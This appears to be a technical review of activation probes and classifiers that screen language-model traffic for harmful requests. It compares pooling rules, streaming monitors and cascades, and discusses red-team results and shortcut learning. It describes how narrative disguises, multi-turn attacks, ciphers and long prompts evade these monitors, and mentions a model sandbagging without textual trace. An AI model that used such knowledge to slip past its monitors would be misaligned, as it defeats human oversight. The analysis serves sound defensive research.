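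Taking a maximum is not enough for a probe to recognise a disguised request. One probe, which the researchers trained with attention pooling and then switched to MultiMax, missed only 3.94% of the narratives, but it also flagged 43.97% of the long harmless prompts and 70.49% of the harmless security conversations. It probably caught the narratives because it had become much more likely to flag any prompt. It was trained with averages, so it never had to learn to keep the highest score in a harmless prompt low. The probe trained with MultiMax from the start had learned to do so, and it flagged only 3.28% of the security conversations but missed 44.78% of the narratives.

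Two other probes gave more mixed results. The rolling attention probe missed 22.97% of the narratives when it used MultiMax after training. Its false alarms on security questions nearly doubled, from 6.71% to 12.75%, but those on ordinary short prompts did not increase. The AlphaEvolve probe missed 27.61% of the narratives and had fewer false alarms than the selected probe on every set except the long harmless prompts. These designs seem to pick up some evidence that the selected probe loses. Both still missed almost three times as many narratives as plain attacks, while missing fewer long attacks than plain short ones.

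Both improvements could also be fragile. The rolling attention probe with MultiMax varied so much between training runs that the researchers chose not to use it in further experiments. With the stricter threshold from the alternative analysis, its miss rate on narrative disguises rose to 53.13%, and the AlphaEvolve probe's rose to 60.09%.

Flash and Pro, which read the text directly, also missed many of the narratives. Flash missed 20.65%, more than twice its rate on plain attacks, and Pro missed 33.87%. Flash flagged 14.09% of the harmless security questions and Pro 6.71%, so part of the gap in their miss rates may reflect how readily each model flags a prompt. Comparing Pro with the selected probe is fairer because they had the same false alarm rate on these questions. Pro's miss rate was lower than the probe's 42.46%, but not by a large margin.

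Rewriting a harmful request as a narrative can accidentally remove its harmful purpose, so Kramár and colleagues used an automated grader to check whether the model's answers were harmful. But the narrative set seems to be exactly as large as the plain set, so it is unclear whether this check removed any prompts or how the researchers counted those that failed it. If harmless narratives remained in the test, the reported miss rates are too high for every method, which could also explain some of the gap between narratives and plain attacks.

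The researchers did not test harmless narratives. A probe that flagged every story about computers would score well on the harmful narratives, and its false alarm rate on ordinary security questions might not reveal that it also flags harmless stories. They also did not train any probe on narratives, so their results can't show whether the probes' failures on narratives come from their training or from the activations they read.

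The selected probe was also weak against attacks that developed over several turns. It missed 26.25% of them, compared with 63.32% for the mean-pooled probe and 13.51% for Flash. Better pooling clearly helped, but a ten-token window can't directly combine an innocent-looking question with a later one that reveals its purpose. The probe depends on the model having already combined them in the later tokens' activations.

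### The overall error score

Kramár and colleagues rank their methods by a weighted average of the error rates on nine test sets:

error = (w₁e₁ + … + w₉e₉) / (w₁ + … + w₉)

Here eᵢ is the miss rate or false alarm rate on one set and wᵢ is its weight. According to the paper, the weight is 50 for each of the two sets of ordinary harmless prompts, 2 for each of the two sets of harmless security prompts, and 5 for each of the five sets of attacks.

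These weights do not reproduce the published scores. They give 4.24% for the selected probe and 3.14% for Flash, but the paper reports 2.64% and 2.04%. A weight of 2 for the attack sets, instead of 5, reproduces all 16 scores in the main results to within 0.04 percentage points, a difference small enough to come from rounding. The researchers may have used the lower weight or scaled the attack sets in a way they don't describe. It is unclear whether the same discrepancy affected the choice of thresholds.

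Changing the weight to 5 would move the rolling attention probe with MultiMax from fourth place to second, ahead of Pro, while Flash would stay first. According to the text, this probe outperforms all the language models, but its published score is 2.50%, worse than Flash at 2.04% and Pro at 2.21%.

The score also puts little weight on long attacks. Their weight is 2, so missing every one adds only 1.75 percentage points, the same as flagging 4% of the long harmless prompts. This is why the mean-pooled probe, which missed almost every long attack, ranks above the moving-average probe. The weights reflect a reasonable preference for leaving ordinary users alone, but they make the overall score a poor measure of whether a probe can handle length or disguise. The error rates on individual test sets measure this better.

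To compare designs on the same score, the researchers repeatedly resampled their 100 training runs of each design, picked the run with the lowest validation error each time, and compared the test scores of the picked runs. The selected probe beat ordinary attention pooling in more than 99.6% of comparisons and the mean-pooled probe in all of them. It beat the AlphaEvolve probe only about half the time, so there is no clear winner among the best designs. This procedure accounts for variation between training runs but not for the uncertainty from having only a few hundred long attacks and narratives.

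Some attention probes trained only on short prompts may have handled long ones well. The run that the researchers selected had a test error of 3.5%, while the best of the 100 runs reached 1.8%. The 1.8% is optimistic because that run was chosen using the test data itself. Still, if the attack sets have a weight of 2, missing 88% of the long attacks alone adds about 1.5 points to the error, so the best run almost certainly caught many more of them. The researchers could not identify that run from the short validation prompts. Adding a few long prompts to the validation set might therefore capture part of the benefit of training on them, with much less compute.

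### Sending uncertain cases to Gemini

Kramár and colleagues also tested a cascade like the one McKenzie and colleagues proposed, with the probe first and Gemini second. The system accepts a prompt if its probe score is at or below a lower threshold and flags it if the score is at or above an upper one. Gemini classifies the prompts that score in between.

To find good thresholds, the researchers start with a system that sends every prompt to Gemini. They then let the probe decide more and more cases, beginning with the lowest and highest scores. At each step they choose the end of the range where avoiding a call to Gemini adds the least error. The error can fall as they do this, because the probe is sometimes right when Gemini is wrong.

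In Google DeepMind's tests, the selected probe combined with Flash had a lower overall error than Flash alone and cost about a fiftieth as much. The probe alone cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as the language models. Flash was a better second stage than Pro at every level of cost, even though the calculation ignored the cost of Pro's internal reasoning. The share of prompts sent to Flash at the point of lowest error is given as 8% in one part of the paper and about 3% in another.

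The improvement is uncertain because the confidence intervals for most settings overlap and the researchers chose the best thresholds using the test data. They argue that using the test data this way matters little because they varied only one parameter, but it still favours the cascade over methods with thresholds fixed in advance.

A cascade also can't catch every narrative the probe misses. If the probe scores a disguised request below the lower threshold, the request never goes to Gemini Flash. If the score falls between the thresholds, Flash still has to flag the request, and it missed a fifth of the narratives when it was run on all of them. The paper reports only the cascade's overall error, which doesn't show how many of the probe's 183 missed narratives it would catch. Reducing the lower threshold would send more of them to Flash, along with more harmless prompts.

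### Tests on another model

The researchers also compared their probe designs on Gemma-2-9B, using datasets on ethics, truthfulness, news topics and text length. Ordinary attention pooling and the AlphaEvolve design both reached a median AUROC of 0.983 across the nine datasets in the results table. MultiMax and rolling attention each reached 0.979, and a logistic regression from earlier work reached 0.951.

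These texts come from the same sources as the training data, so the comparison did not test the probes on an unfamiliar kind of input. Here the new pooling rules offered no advantage over ordinary attention pooling, but they lost almost no accuracy. The comparison included no cyberattack requests, million-token prompts or narrative disguises. The main findings on length and disguise therefore rest on one model and one kind of harm.

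On Gemma, a linear probe trained with the researchers' own code reached only 0.815, far below the 0.951 of the earlier logistic regression. The researchers attribute this to training settings chosen for much larger probes. The same settings may have hurt the mean-pooled linear probe, the weakest in the Gemini results. Dilution would probably have made it fail on long prompts anyway, but better training might have reduced the 47.56% of narratives and 70.48% of jailbreaks that it missed.

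## Probes that score text as it arrives

Kramár and colleagues' probes give one score to a complete prompt. But users see a model's answer as the model writes it, so stopping a harmful answer partway requires a monitor that gives a score at every token, based only on the text so far. Researchers call these streaming monitors.

Tests of these probes usually count a text as unsafe if the monitor triggers at any token, according to *NExT-Guard* (2026). The decision therefore depends on the highest running score, however the score is computed. Harmless text after a harmful passage can't cancel an alarm, but a long harmless text creates many chances for a false alarm.

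Some rules make this worse by adding up risk over the whole text. The detector in *TRACE* (2026) estimates a small probability qᵢ of harm at each token and combines the estimates as

Rₜ = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₜ)

which can never fall. If every harmless token had a q of 0.0001, the risk would reach 10% after 1,000 tokens and 63% after 10,000. A detector with this rule must learn to give harmless tokens values very close to zero, or long texts will trigger it by length alone.

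A correct alarm can also come too late, but most studies count an alarm at any point as a success. *LLM Safety From Within* reruns a whole-text detector on increasingly long prefixes of a text and measures recall at the point where the unsafe part starts and 32, 64, 128 and 256 tokens later.

### The moving-average probe

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are guard models trained on examples that language models write based on a list of permitted and forbidden content. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku as the guard for Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for cheaper monitors that reuse the main model's computation. They tested the monitors only on prompts, which make up most of the tokens a chatbot processes, but one of their rules works token by token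 and so suits streaming.

The rule keeps a running average of the token scores:

mₜ = αpₜ + (1 − α)mₜ₋₁

where pₜ is the probe's estimate at token t, between 0 and 1, m₀ is zero, and α is 0.5. The prompt's score is the highest mₜ. Since pₜ can't exceed 1, one token can lift the average from zero to at most 0.5, and n tokens in a row can lift it to at most 1 − 0.5ⁿ. A threshold of 0.9 would require four high-scoring tokens in a row.

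The training set had about 70,000 prompts, half of them seeking information about biological weapons. Many were disguised, for example with jailbreak templates or ciphers, whereas Doda used plain prompts. The harmful test prompts were about 4,000 disguised questions, some with disguises absent from training, and 2,500 prompts from earlier human testing.

The main measure was log-space AUROC, which averages recall over false alarm rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale. The range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%, so monitors that work well at low false alarm rates score higher. The costs in the table are partly illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential.

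| Monitor | Added computation, share of main model | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% | Worse than a separate classifier costing 0.6% |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question | 3% | Similar to the moving-average probe |
| Main model with its last layer retrained | 4.25% | Similar to a separate classifier costing 25% |

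The mean and moving-average probes have the same weights, trained on activations averaged over the prompt. They differ only in how they pool at test time, so the gap in their results is entirely due to pooling. Cunningham and colleagues attribute it to dilution in long inputs, which is plausible, although they don't break the results down by length. In Google DeepMind's later test, moving-average pooling caught nearly all long attacks, which fits this explanation, but it also raised many false alarms.

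The added question is meant to address the weakness of last-token probes. Text appended to the conversation asks whether it contains information that enables biological harm, and warns that the harm may be buried or disguised as fiction. The probe then reads the last token. The question directs the model's attention to specific content, which an ordinary last-token probe does not do. But it did no better than the moving average here, and it adds delay.

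Retraining the last layer worked better than any probe, and retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers gave no clear further gain. So most of the information needed for detection seems to be available near the end of the network, but a linear probe can't use all of it. The retraining is done on a separate copy, so the chatbot's answers don't change.

The researchers also used each cheap monitor as a first stage that passes suspicious prompts to a full-size classifier. If c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on, the total cost is

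c = c₁ + f·c₂

If the probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the second stage and f is 5%, the total is 5.1% of the second stage's compute. The best combinations reduce compute more than tenfold without a significant loss in detection. However, the human testers whose prompts appear in the test set were attacking other classifiers and did not know about these probes. People trying to defeat the probes might find weaknesses that the test set does not cover.

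### A loss for text that is not yet harmful

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, developed a probe that scores a prompt together with the answer so far. An answer can look harmless when read without its prompt. The probe is meant to detect information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The labels describe whole exchanges, so they can train the probe to give the wrong score to early text. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to harmful content. A standard loss would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the shared paragraph, because half the examples containing it are labelled harmful, but the score should be low in both cases.

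The researchers made two changes to address this. First, they replace each raw token score with the mean of the last 16, written z̄ₜ. Second, they weight the loss at each position by how harmful the probe judges that position to be:

L = Σ wₜ·Lₜ, with wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(z̄ⱼ/τ)

Here Lₜ is the cross-entropy loss at position t and τ is a temperature, set to 1. Positions with low scores add little to the loss, so the probe can give a harmless beginning a low score even when the exchange later becomes harmful. In a harmless exchange, the same weights concentrate the loss on the passage with the highest scores, which trains the probe to keep its peak score low, as training with MultiMax did for the Gemini probes.

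The weights come from softmax, so a large number of harmless windows can dilute the weight on harmful ones during training. Take a harmful exchange with 20 windows scoring +4 and all others scoring −4, again with invented numbers. Each harmful window gets e⁸ (about 2,981) times the weight of a harmless one. The harmful windows hold 98% of the weight among 1,000 harmless windows, but only 6% among 900,000. Training on the longer exchange would mostly push the probe towards labelling harmless text as harmful. After training, the probe no longer uses the weights. It keeps a moving average of its scores, which requires storing only one number between tokens, and an alarm at any point blocks the rest of the answer.

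### Results on a fixed test set

To compare designs, Cunningham and colleagues trained probes on Claude Sonnet 4 and tested them on about 7,000 exchanges from human testers whose work was not in the training data. They set each threshold so that the monitor refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats with ChatGPT. That is a tenth of the 1% false alarm rate common in other studies, but most WildChat conversations have nothing to do with weapons. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, a difference that the WildChat rate does not show.

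With both changes and all layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The probe beat a small separate classifier and almost matched a larger one built from Claude Haiku 4.5. An attack counts as successful if the answer is harmful and the probe never flags it, so the 1.4% equals a miss rate only if every exchange contains a harmful answer. The figure may also be too low, because a flag counts even if it comes after the harmful content.

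Smoothing and weighting each lowered attack success rates, and combining them lowered the rates most. The combination also beat a loss that trains directly on the highest score so far. That loss is closer to actual use, but the probe learns only from the highest-scoring position, which can make training harder. A window of about 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or much longer windows did worse.

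The probe and the separate classifiers made different errors. On the attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with the Haiku classifier's worked better than using either alone. The researchers chose the averaging weights on the test data, but equal weights did nearly as well, so this probably matters little.

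These tests provide little evidence about the effect of length. The researchers cut all exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens, compared with 900,000 in the Gemini tests, and did not report results separately by length or type of disguise.

### Human testing of the whole system

The final system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two stages. A linear probe scores every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The decision then depends on a weighted average of the two scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier.

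Paid testers tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. The researchers called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of them, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The table compares the system with three others that had no probe and gives computation relative to the first row.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Added computation | Real traffic refused |
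|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The probe clearly saved computation, because it passed only about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. Whether it improved robustness is much less certain, because testers found only one vulnerability. If attempts were independent and the new system were no better than the two-stage system without a probe, they would still have had about a 48% chance of finding at most one in 198,000 attempts. Even at the first system's rate, the chance would be about 12%. The systems also guarded different models, and the researchers changed the rewards and half the questions between rounds.

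The test also doesn't isolate the probe, since the classifier and the model's own refusals stopped attacks too. It still gives some evidence that the probe didn't often miss attacks at its first-stage threshold. The system can block an exchange only after the probe escalates it, so frequent misses should have let testers find more ways through. But a probe working alone would catch fewer attacks, because a threshold that refuses 0.1% of traffic flags far fewer exchanges than one that escalates 5.5%.

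The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of scoring real traffic in the background, from December 2025 to January 2026. It is much lower than the 0.38% reported for the original Constitutional Classifiers, but slightly higher than the 0.036% for the two-stage system without a probe.

### Several windows in place of one

He et al. argue that streaming probes rely too much on a few high-scoring tokens, so a technical term in a harmless conversation can trigger them. Their training objective starts with the same 16-token averages as the probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* but uses them differently.

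First, they pick the eight windows with the highest averages and take the mean of those eight:

s = (z̄₍₁₎ + z̄₍₂₎ + … + z̄₍₈₎) / 8

where z̄₍₁₎ is the highest window average, z̄₍₂₎ the next highest, and so on. The cross-entropy loss applies to s alone. A harmful exchange needs eight high windows to get a high score, and in a harmless exchange even the eight most suspicious windows must stay low.

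Second, they add a penalty for uneven scores. Each window gets a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with its score, and the penalty is the weighted variance:

V = Σ pₜ(z̄ₜ − μ)² / Σ pₜ, with pₜ = 1 / (1 + exp(−z̄ₜ/2))

where μ is the weighted average of the window scores. An isolated spike far above the rest makes V large. The researchers add 0.01 × V to the loss for harmless exchanges only. Penalising harmful exchanges as well made detection worse, probably because a real harmful passage should stand out from the text around it.

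After training, the probe smooths the scores with a moving average instead of selecting eight windows as it did during training. Each new value gets a weight of 0.1, so 90% of the weight falls on the last 22 positions. Anthropic's 2025 rule uses a weight of 0.5.

### The reported gain of 35.55%

He and colleagues report that recall at a 1% false alarm rate improved by 35.55% over strong streaming baselines. This is probably a difference in percentage points, though they don't say so. The 16.80% gain in log-space AUROC that they report alongside it is exactly the difference between 82.15 for their probe and 65.35 for the *Constitutional Classifiers++* design on Llama-3.1-8B. As a proportion, that gain would be 25.7%. If recall rose by 35.55 points, the earlier design caught at most 64.45% of the harmful exchanges.

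The figures are averages over two biology test sets. One combines the human testers' attacks with harmless WildChat conversations, and the other is a private collection of harmful and harmless biology conversations. For two models, the published averages are enough to calculate the earlier design's score on the private set.

| Log-space AUROC | Attacks and WildChat, earlier design | Attacks and WildChat, new design | Biology conversations, earlier design | Biology conversations, new design |
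|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.7 | 94.1 | 35.1 | 66.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.2 | 95.2 | 46.9 | 74.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from the private set, where harmful and harmless conversations share a subject. This fits the aim of reducing false alarms on technical language, but other researchers can't check that result. The rolling attention probe from the Gemini study showed an even larger contrast when He and colleagues trained it on Llama, scoring 93.4 on the first set and 19.6 on the second.

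The advantage was smaller elsewhere. On chemistry, the researchers report gains of 4.0, 7.9 and 1.6 points on three models in one part of the paper, but their comparison of components implies gains of 2.8, 2.8 and 1.7. On the high-stakes conversations from McKenzie and colleagues, the gains were about one point or less, and simpler rules sometimes did better.

### One short passage in a long script

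In this design, requiring several pieces of evidence creates only a small risk of missing a single harmful passage, because the windows overlap. Eight neighbouring windows cover only 23 tokens, so one sentence can fill all of them.

Because the windows overlap, the rule also does not strictly require more than one piece of evidence. Each token appears in 16 windows. If one technical term has a very high score and the tokens around it all score the same, the eight highest windows all contain that term and have the same average, so taking their mean gives the same score as using the highest window alone. The penalty for uneven scores discourages such spikes, but it accounts for only 3.3 of the 16.8 points gained on Llama. Choosing eight windows accounts for the other 13.5.

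Less dilution in training may explain part of that gain, though He and colleagues did not test this. The weighted loss in *Constitutional Classifiers++* still gives some weight to the harmless parts of a harmful exchange, and their total weight grows with length. Taking only eight windows leaves the rest of the exchange out of the calculation, however long it is.

The next table reuses the invented scores from the first worked example, with +4 for each harmful token and −1 for each harmless one. The values in the last column use the moving average that the probe applies after training. The length of the surrounding script does not affect any of the values, as long as there are at least a few dozen harmless tokens on each side.

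| Length of harmful passage | Highest window | Mean of the eight highest windows | Highest score in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | +0.56 | +0.56 | +0.21 |
| 10 tokens | +2.13 | +2.09 | +1.25 |
| 23 tokens | +4.00 | +4.00 | +3.03 |
| 50 tokens | +4.00 | +4.00 | +3.94 |

Selecting eight windows barely lowers the score, even for a ten-token passage. Smoothing lowers the scores of short passages more, and a phrase of four tokens or fewer would stay below zero. Harmful requests are usually longer than that, so the design should resist dilution about as well as a rolling maximum. However, a script that lowers the scores of the harmful tokens themselves would defeat both in the same way.

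False alarms are the greater concern in long scripts, as they are with other rules that rely on the highest scores. He and colleagues acknowledge that their probe does worse in long professional conversations full of technical terms. Their weapons-related exchanges averaged about 3,000 tokens, and they did not test the probe on book-length prompts or against attackers who knew how it worked.

### Which layers and activations to read

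Most of the probes in earlier sections read one layer, but both of the 2026 streaming probes read all layers, joining each token's activations from all of them into one long list. In the fixed test of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, every smaller selection of layers did worse. Reading all layers also avoids choosing a layer before knowing what kind of prompt will arrive.

The extra computation is small. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a guard model with 4 billion parameters. Storage is a bigger problem. At two bytes per number, one token's activations would take about 377 kilobytes, and a 20,000-token exchange would take 7.5 gigabytes. The researchers found it faster to recompute activations during training than to save and reload them, whereas Kramár and colleagues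 recommend the opposite for probes on a single layer.

A developer can also choose which part of a layer to read. The activations described so far come from the residual stream, the vector that passes from layer to layer. Each layer adds to it an attention output, which carries content from earlier tokens, and the output of a small neural network called the MLP, which processes each token separately. He and colleagues trained probes on each of these three vectors.

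| Gain over the residual stream, log-space AUROC | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, best alternative | 1.5 points (attention) | 3.6 points (MLP) | 2.4 points (attention) |
| Chemistry, best alternative | 12 points (MLP) | 6.6 points (MLP) | 10.9 points (MLP) |

The residual stream probably contains the relevant information. Subtracting one layer's residual activation from the next gives the sum of the two outputs that the layer added. A linear probe that reads every layer can perform this subtraction, but it can't separate the two outputs. The gain may therefore come partly from keeping them separate and partly from training finding a useful signal more easily when earlier layers' contributions are not mixed in. The best activation type varies with the subject and the model, so a developer would have to test it each time. No one has compared these types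 on very long prompts.

A probe depends on the model understanding the text, whichever activations it reads. He and colleagues encoded messages with five ciphers that Llama-3.1-8B could not read, and their probe's AUROC fell to between 0.61 and 0.64. After they trained the model to read the ciphers, the same probe reached 0.97 to 0.99 without retraining. A probe may therefore still detect disguised text that the model can read, provided that the text's meaning produces activations similar to those of plain text.

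### Probes in current products

Anthropic has extended its use of probes from weapons to cyberattacks. *Section 3*, an independent summary of the cybersecurity part of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes probes that monitor three categories of use. According to the security company NeuralTrust, Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, uses two stages, as in *Constitutional Classifiers++*: a probe screens all traffic, and a language model checks the conversations the probe flags. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 says that classifiers also guard against chemical and biological misuse in real time.

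False alarms are still a problem in these systems. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, the model's safeguards deliberately block some harmless requests. They produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's safeguards did at launch, but trigger more often than Opus 5's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, describes a wider safety margin against jailbreaks, which is temporary while the company works to reduce false alarms. This margin applies to whole safeguard systems, so it doesn't show how many false alarms start with a probe.

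Anthropic has also added a monitor that runs after each answer is complete. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude then receives a short instruction and assesses the safety of the whole conversation. The approach resembles the added question in the 2025 study, but the model writes out its assessment instead of having a probe read its activations. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

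On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false alarm rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they would not reveal harmful conversations that both missed. The method also assesses conversations too late to stop the answer. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, it only flags conversations for review, and Anthropic still relies on its real-time safeguards to block requests.

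## Whether probes detect intent or vocabulary

He et al. based their objective on several windows because a single technical term could trigger earlier probes in a harmless conversation. Errors like this suggest that a probe may learn which words tend to appear in harmful requests without learning what makes a request harmful. Researchers call this shortcut learning, in which a classifier relies on a feature that predicts the label in its training data but has no necessary connection to it. A probe that relied on trigger words would flag a harmless thriller that contained them and miss a harmful request told as a story in ordinary words.

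### How a shortcut forms

Suppose an activation had only two entries, v and u. v is +5 if the wording is typical of harmful requests and −5 if it isn't, and u is +1 if the purpose is harmful and −1 if it is harmless.

| Prompt | v | u | Score, trained on plain prompts | Score, trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | +5 | +1 | +26 | +1 |
| Ordinary harmless question | −5 | −1 | −26 | −1 |
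| Harmful request told as a story | −5 | +1 | −24 | +1 |
| Harmless thriller | +5 | −1 | +24 | −1 |

If the training set contains only the two plain kinds of prompt, both entries predict the label perfectly. Logistic regression then weights each entry in proportion to how much it differs between the classes, so the score is proportional to 5v + u. The probe classifies every plain prompt correctly but misses the story and flags the thriller. If the training set contains all four kinds in equal numbers, v no longer predicts the label, and the probe puts all its weight on u.

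The example assumes that the activations contain an entry for purpose. If they didn't, no choice of training data would help.

### Prompts from unfamiliar sources

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that probes learn superficial patterns. They trained last-token probes on the final layer of seven Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy was above 98% when the training and test prompts came from the same pair of datasets, one harmful and one harmless.

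In a harder test, each probe was trained on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and one of two sets of harmful questions. It was then tested on three unseen datasets. AdvBench and HarmBench contain only harmful requests, and Dolly contains only harmless prompts.

| Model | Harmful training set | Accuracy, same sources | AdvBench caught | HarmBench caught | Dolly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
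| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 41.7% | 29.0% | 14.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 15.2% | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 14.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 43.4% | 30.5% | 16.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 2.3% | 2.0% | 11.0% |

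No probe on any of the seven models caught more than 44% of either harmful set. Doda's last-token probes caught at least 96% of the plain requests in both sets, which were new to those probes too. Since the requests here are also plain, last-token probes don't always fail this way, and the training data probably explain much of the failure. The harmful training prompts were questions and the harmless ones were mostly instructions. AdvBench consists of instructions, so a probe that had learned to separate questions from instructions would classify its requests as harmless. This can't be the whole explanation, because such a probe would also flag the many questions in Dolly, and these probes flagged few of Dolly's prompts.

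All the results are also accuracies at a fixed threshold, which may no longer have been suitable for the new datasets. Reporting AUROC would have shown how much this mattered.

Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which use only counts of words and short word sequences. On prompts from the same sources as the training data, these reached 84% to 100% accuracy, mostly above 95%. Probes on the models' first layer, where little processing has taken place, reached 94% to 98%. High accuracy on such a test is therefore no evidence of whether a probe detects harm or counts words, since two classifiers can reach the same accuracy using different features.

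### Keeping the form and removing the harm

A more direct test used GPT-4o to replace the dangerous words in each harmful prompt with harmless ones while keeping the prompt's form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". GPT-4o then reworded these cleaned prompts to change their form. The table gives results for probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless set. Both the cleaned and the reworded prompts are harmless, so every flag on them is a false alarm.

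| Model | Source of prompts | Accuracy, originals | Cleaned prompts flagged | Reworded prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

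The probes' decisions usually stayed the same when the harmful content was replaced, but usually flipped when the prompt was reworded. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned "instructional patterns", the typical phrasing and structure of harmful prompts. They identify trigger words as a second shortcut, because the probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless questions in XSTest. Logistic regression and a small neural network also failed on the cleaned prompts, so the problem doesn't depend on the type of classifier.

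The cleaned prompts are a good test of what these probes learned, but they don't reliably show what a probe could learn. Training included no harmless prompts written like those in AdvBench or HarmBench, so it did not penalise the probe for relying on that form. Some replacements also produced strange text. The instructions to GPT-4o called for similar-sounding words and included "lauder clothes" as a replacement for "launder money".

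The researchers did not reword the harmful originals in the same way. If they had, and the probes had missed the reworded versions too, the experiment would have shown directly that a change of form can hide a harmful request, which is the failure that matters for narratives.

### Traces of the dataset

Even punctuation can serve as a shortcut. Llorente-Saguer (2026) points out in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* that AdvBench requests all end with a full stop, while Alpaca instructions usually don't. A classifier using only final punctuation would separate the two almost perfectly. A last-token probe may read that full stop. This could explain some of the false alarms on cleaned AdvBench prompts, but it would explain the recovery after rewording only if GPT-4o also changed the punctuation.

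More varied training data should make accidental cues less useful to a probe. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, including harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections. He repeatedly trained a last-token probe on all the datasets but one and tested it on the one left out. On Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets and 0.912 when they didn't. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8 to 16.5 points.

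Six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so recognising the dataset was often enough to determine the label. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the raw activations 89% of the time. Fomin tried several standard remedies, such as giving some examples more weight and removing the directions that identify the dataset, but none closed the gap. Removing those directions is difficult because they partly overlap with the directions that separate malicious from harmless prompts.

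An AUROC of 0.912 is still high, so variety seems to help. But when HarmBench was left out, the probe caught only 43% of HarmBench requests at the last token of the user's message. Reading the last token of the chat template instead raised this to 65%. According to Zhao and colleagues, that position mainly reflects an upcoming refusal, so the gain on plain requests may not carry over to wrappers that stop the model from refusing.

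### What an AUROC below 0.10 means

*The Illusion of Intent* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) makes the strongest claim, calling probes "sophisticated keyword counters". When the researchers removed the words that best predicted the label, AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 on several models.

An AUROC of 0.10 means the ranking was reversed, since guessing would give 0.5 and flipping the scores would give 0.90. The edited prompts must therefore still have differed systematically in a way that affected the probe. A missing signal would instead give an AUROC near 0.5, as in *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*. In that paper, the AUROC for detecting sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability, was 0.89 in ordinary tests but 0.51 on models trained to sandbag without mentioning it in their text.

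A small opposite difference could produce the reversal. Suppose trigger words add 6 points to the score of every harmful prompt, while another feature, such as sentence structure, makes these prompts score 1 point lower than harmless ones. Every harmful prompt then scores 5 points higher than the harmless ones. Deleting the trigger words makes every harmful prompt score 1 point lower than the harmless ones, so AUROC falls from 1 to 0. The deletions might also have created the difference, for example by making harmful prompts less grammatical than harmless ones.

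The result shows that the probes' ranking depended on the deleted words, but the activations may still have contained other evidence of intent. Deleting words can also remove the harmful content itself. Without its last word, "How to make a bomb" gives even a human reader no reason for suspicion, so a perfect detector would also fail to flag it. Training a new probe on the edited prompts would show how much usable information remained, and deleting the same number of unimportant words would show how much of the change came from damaged text.

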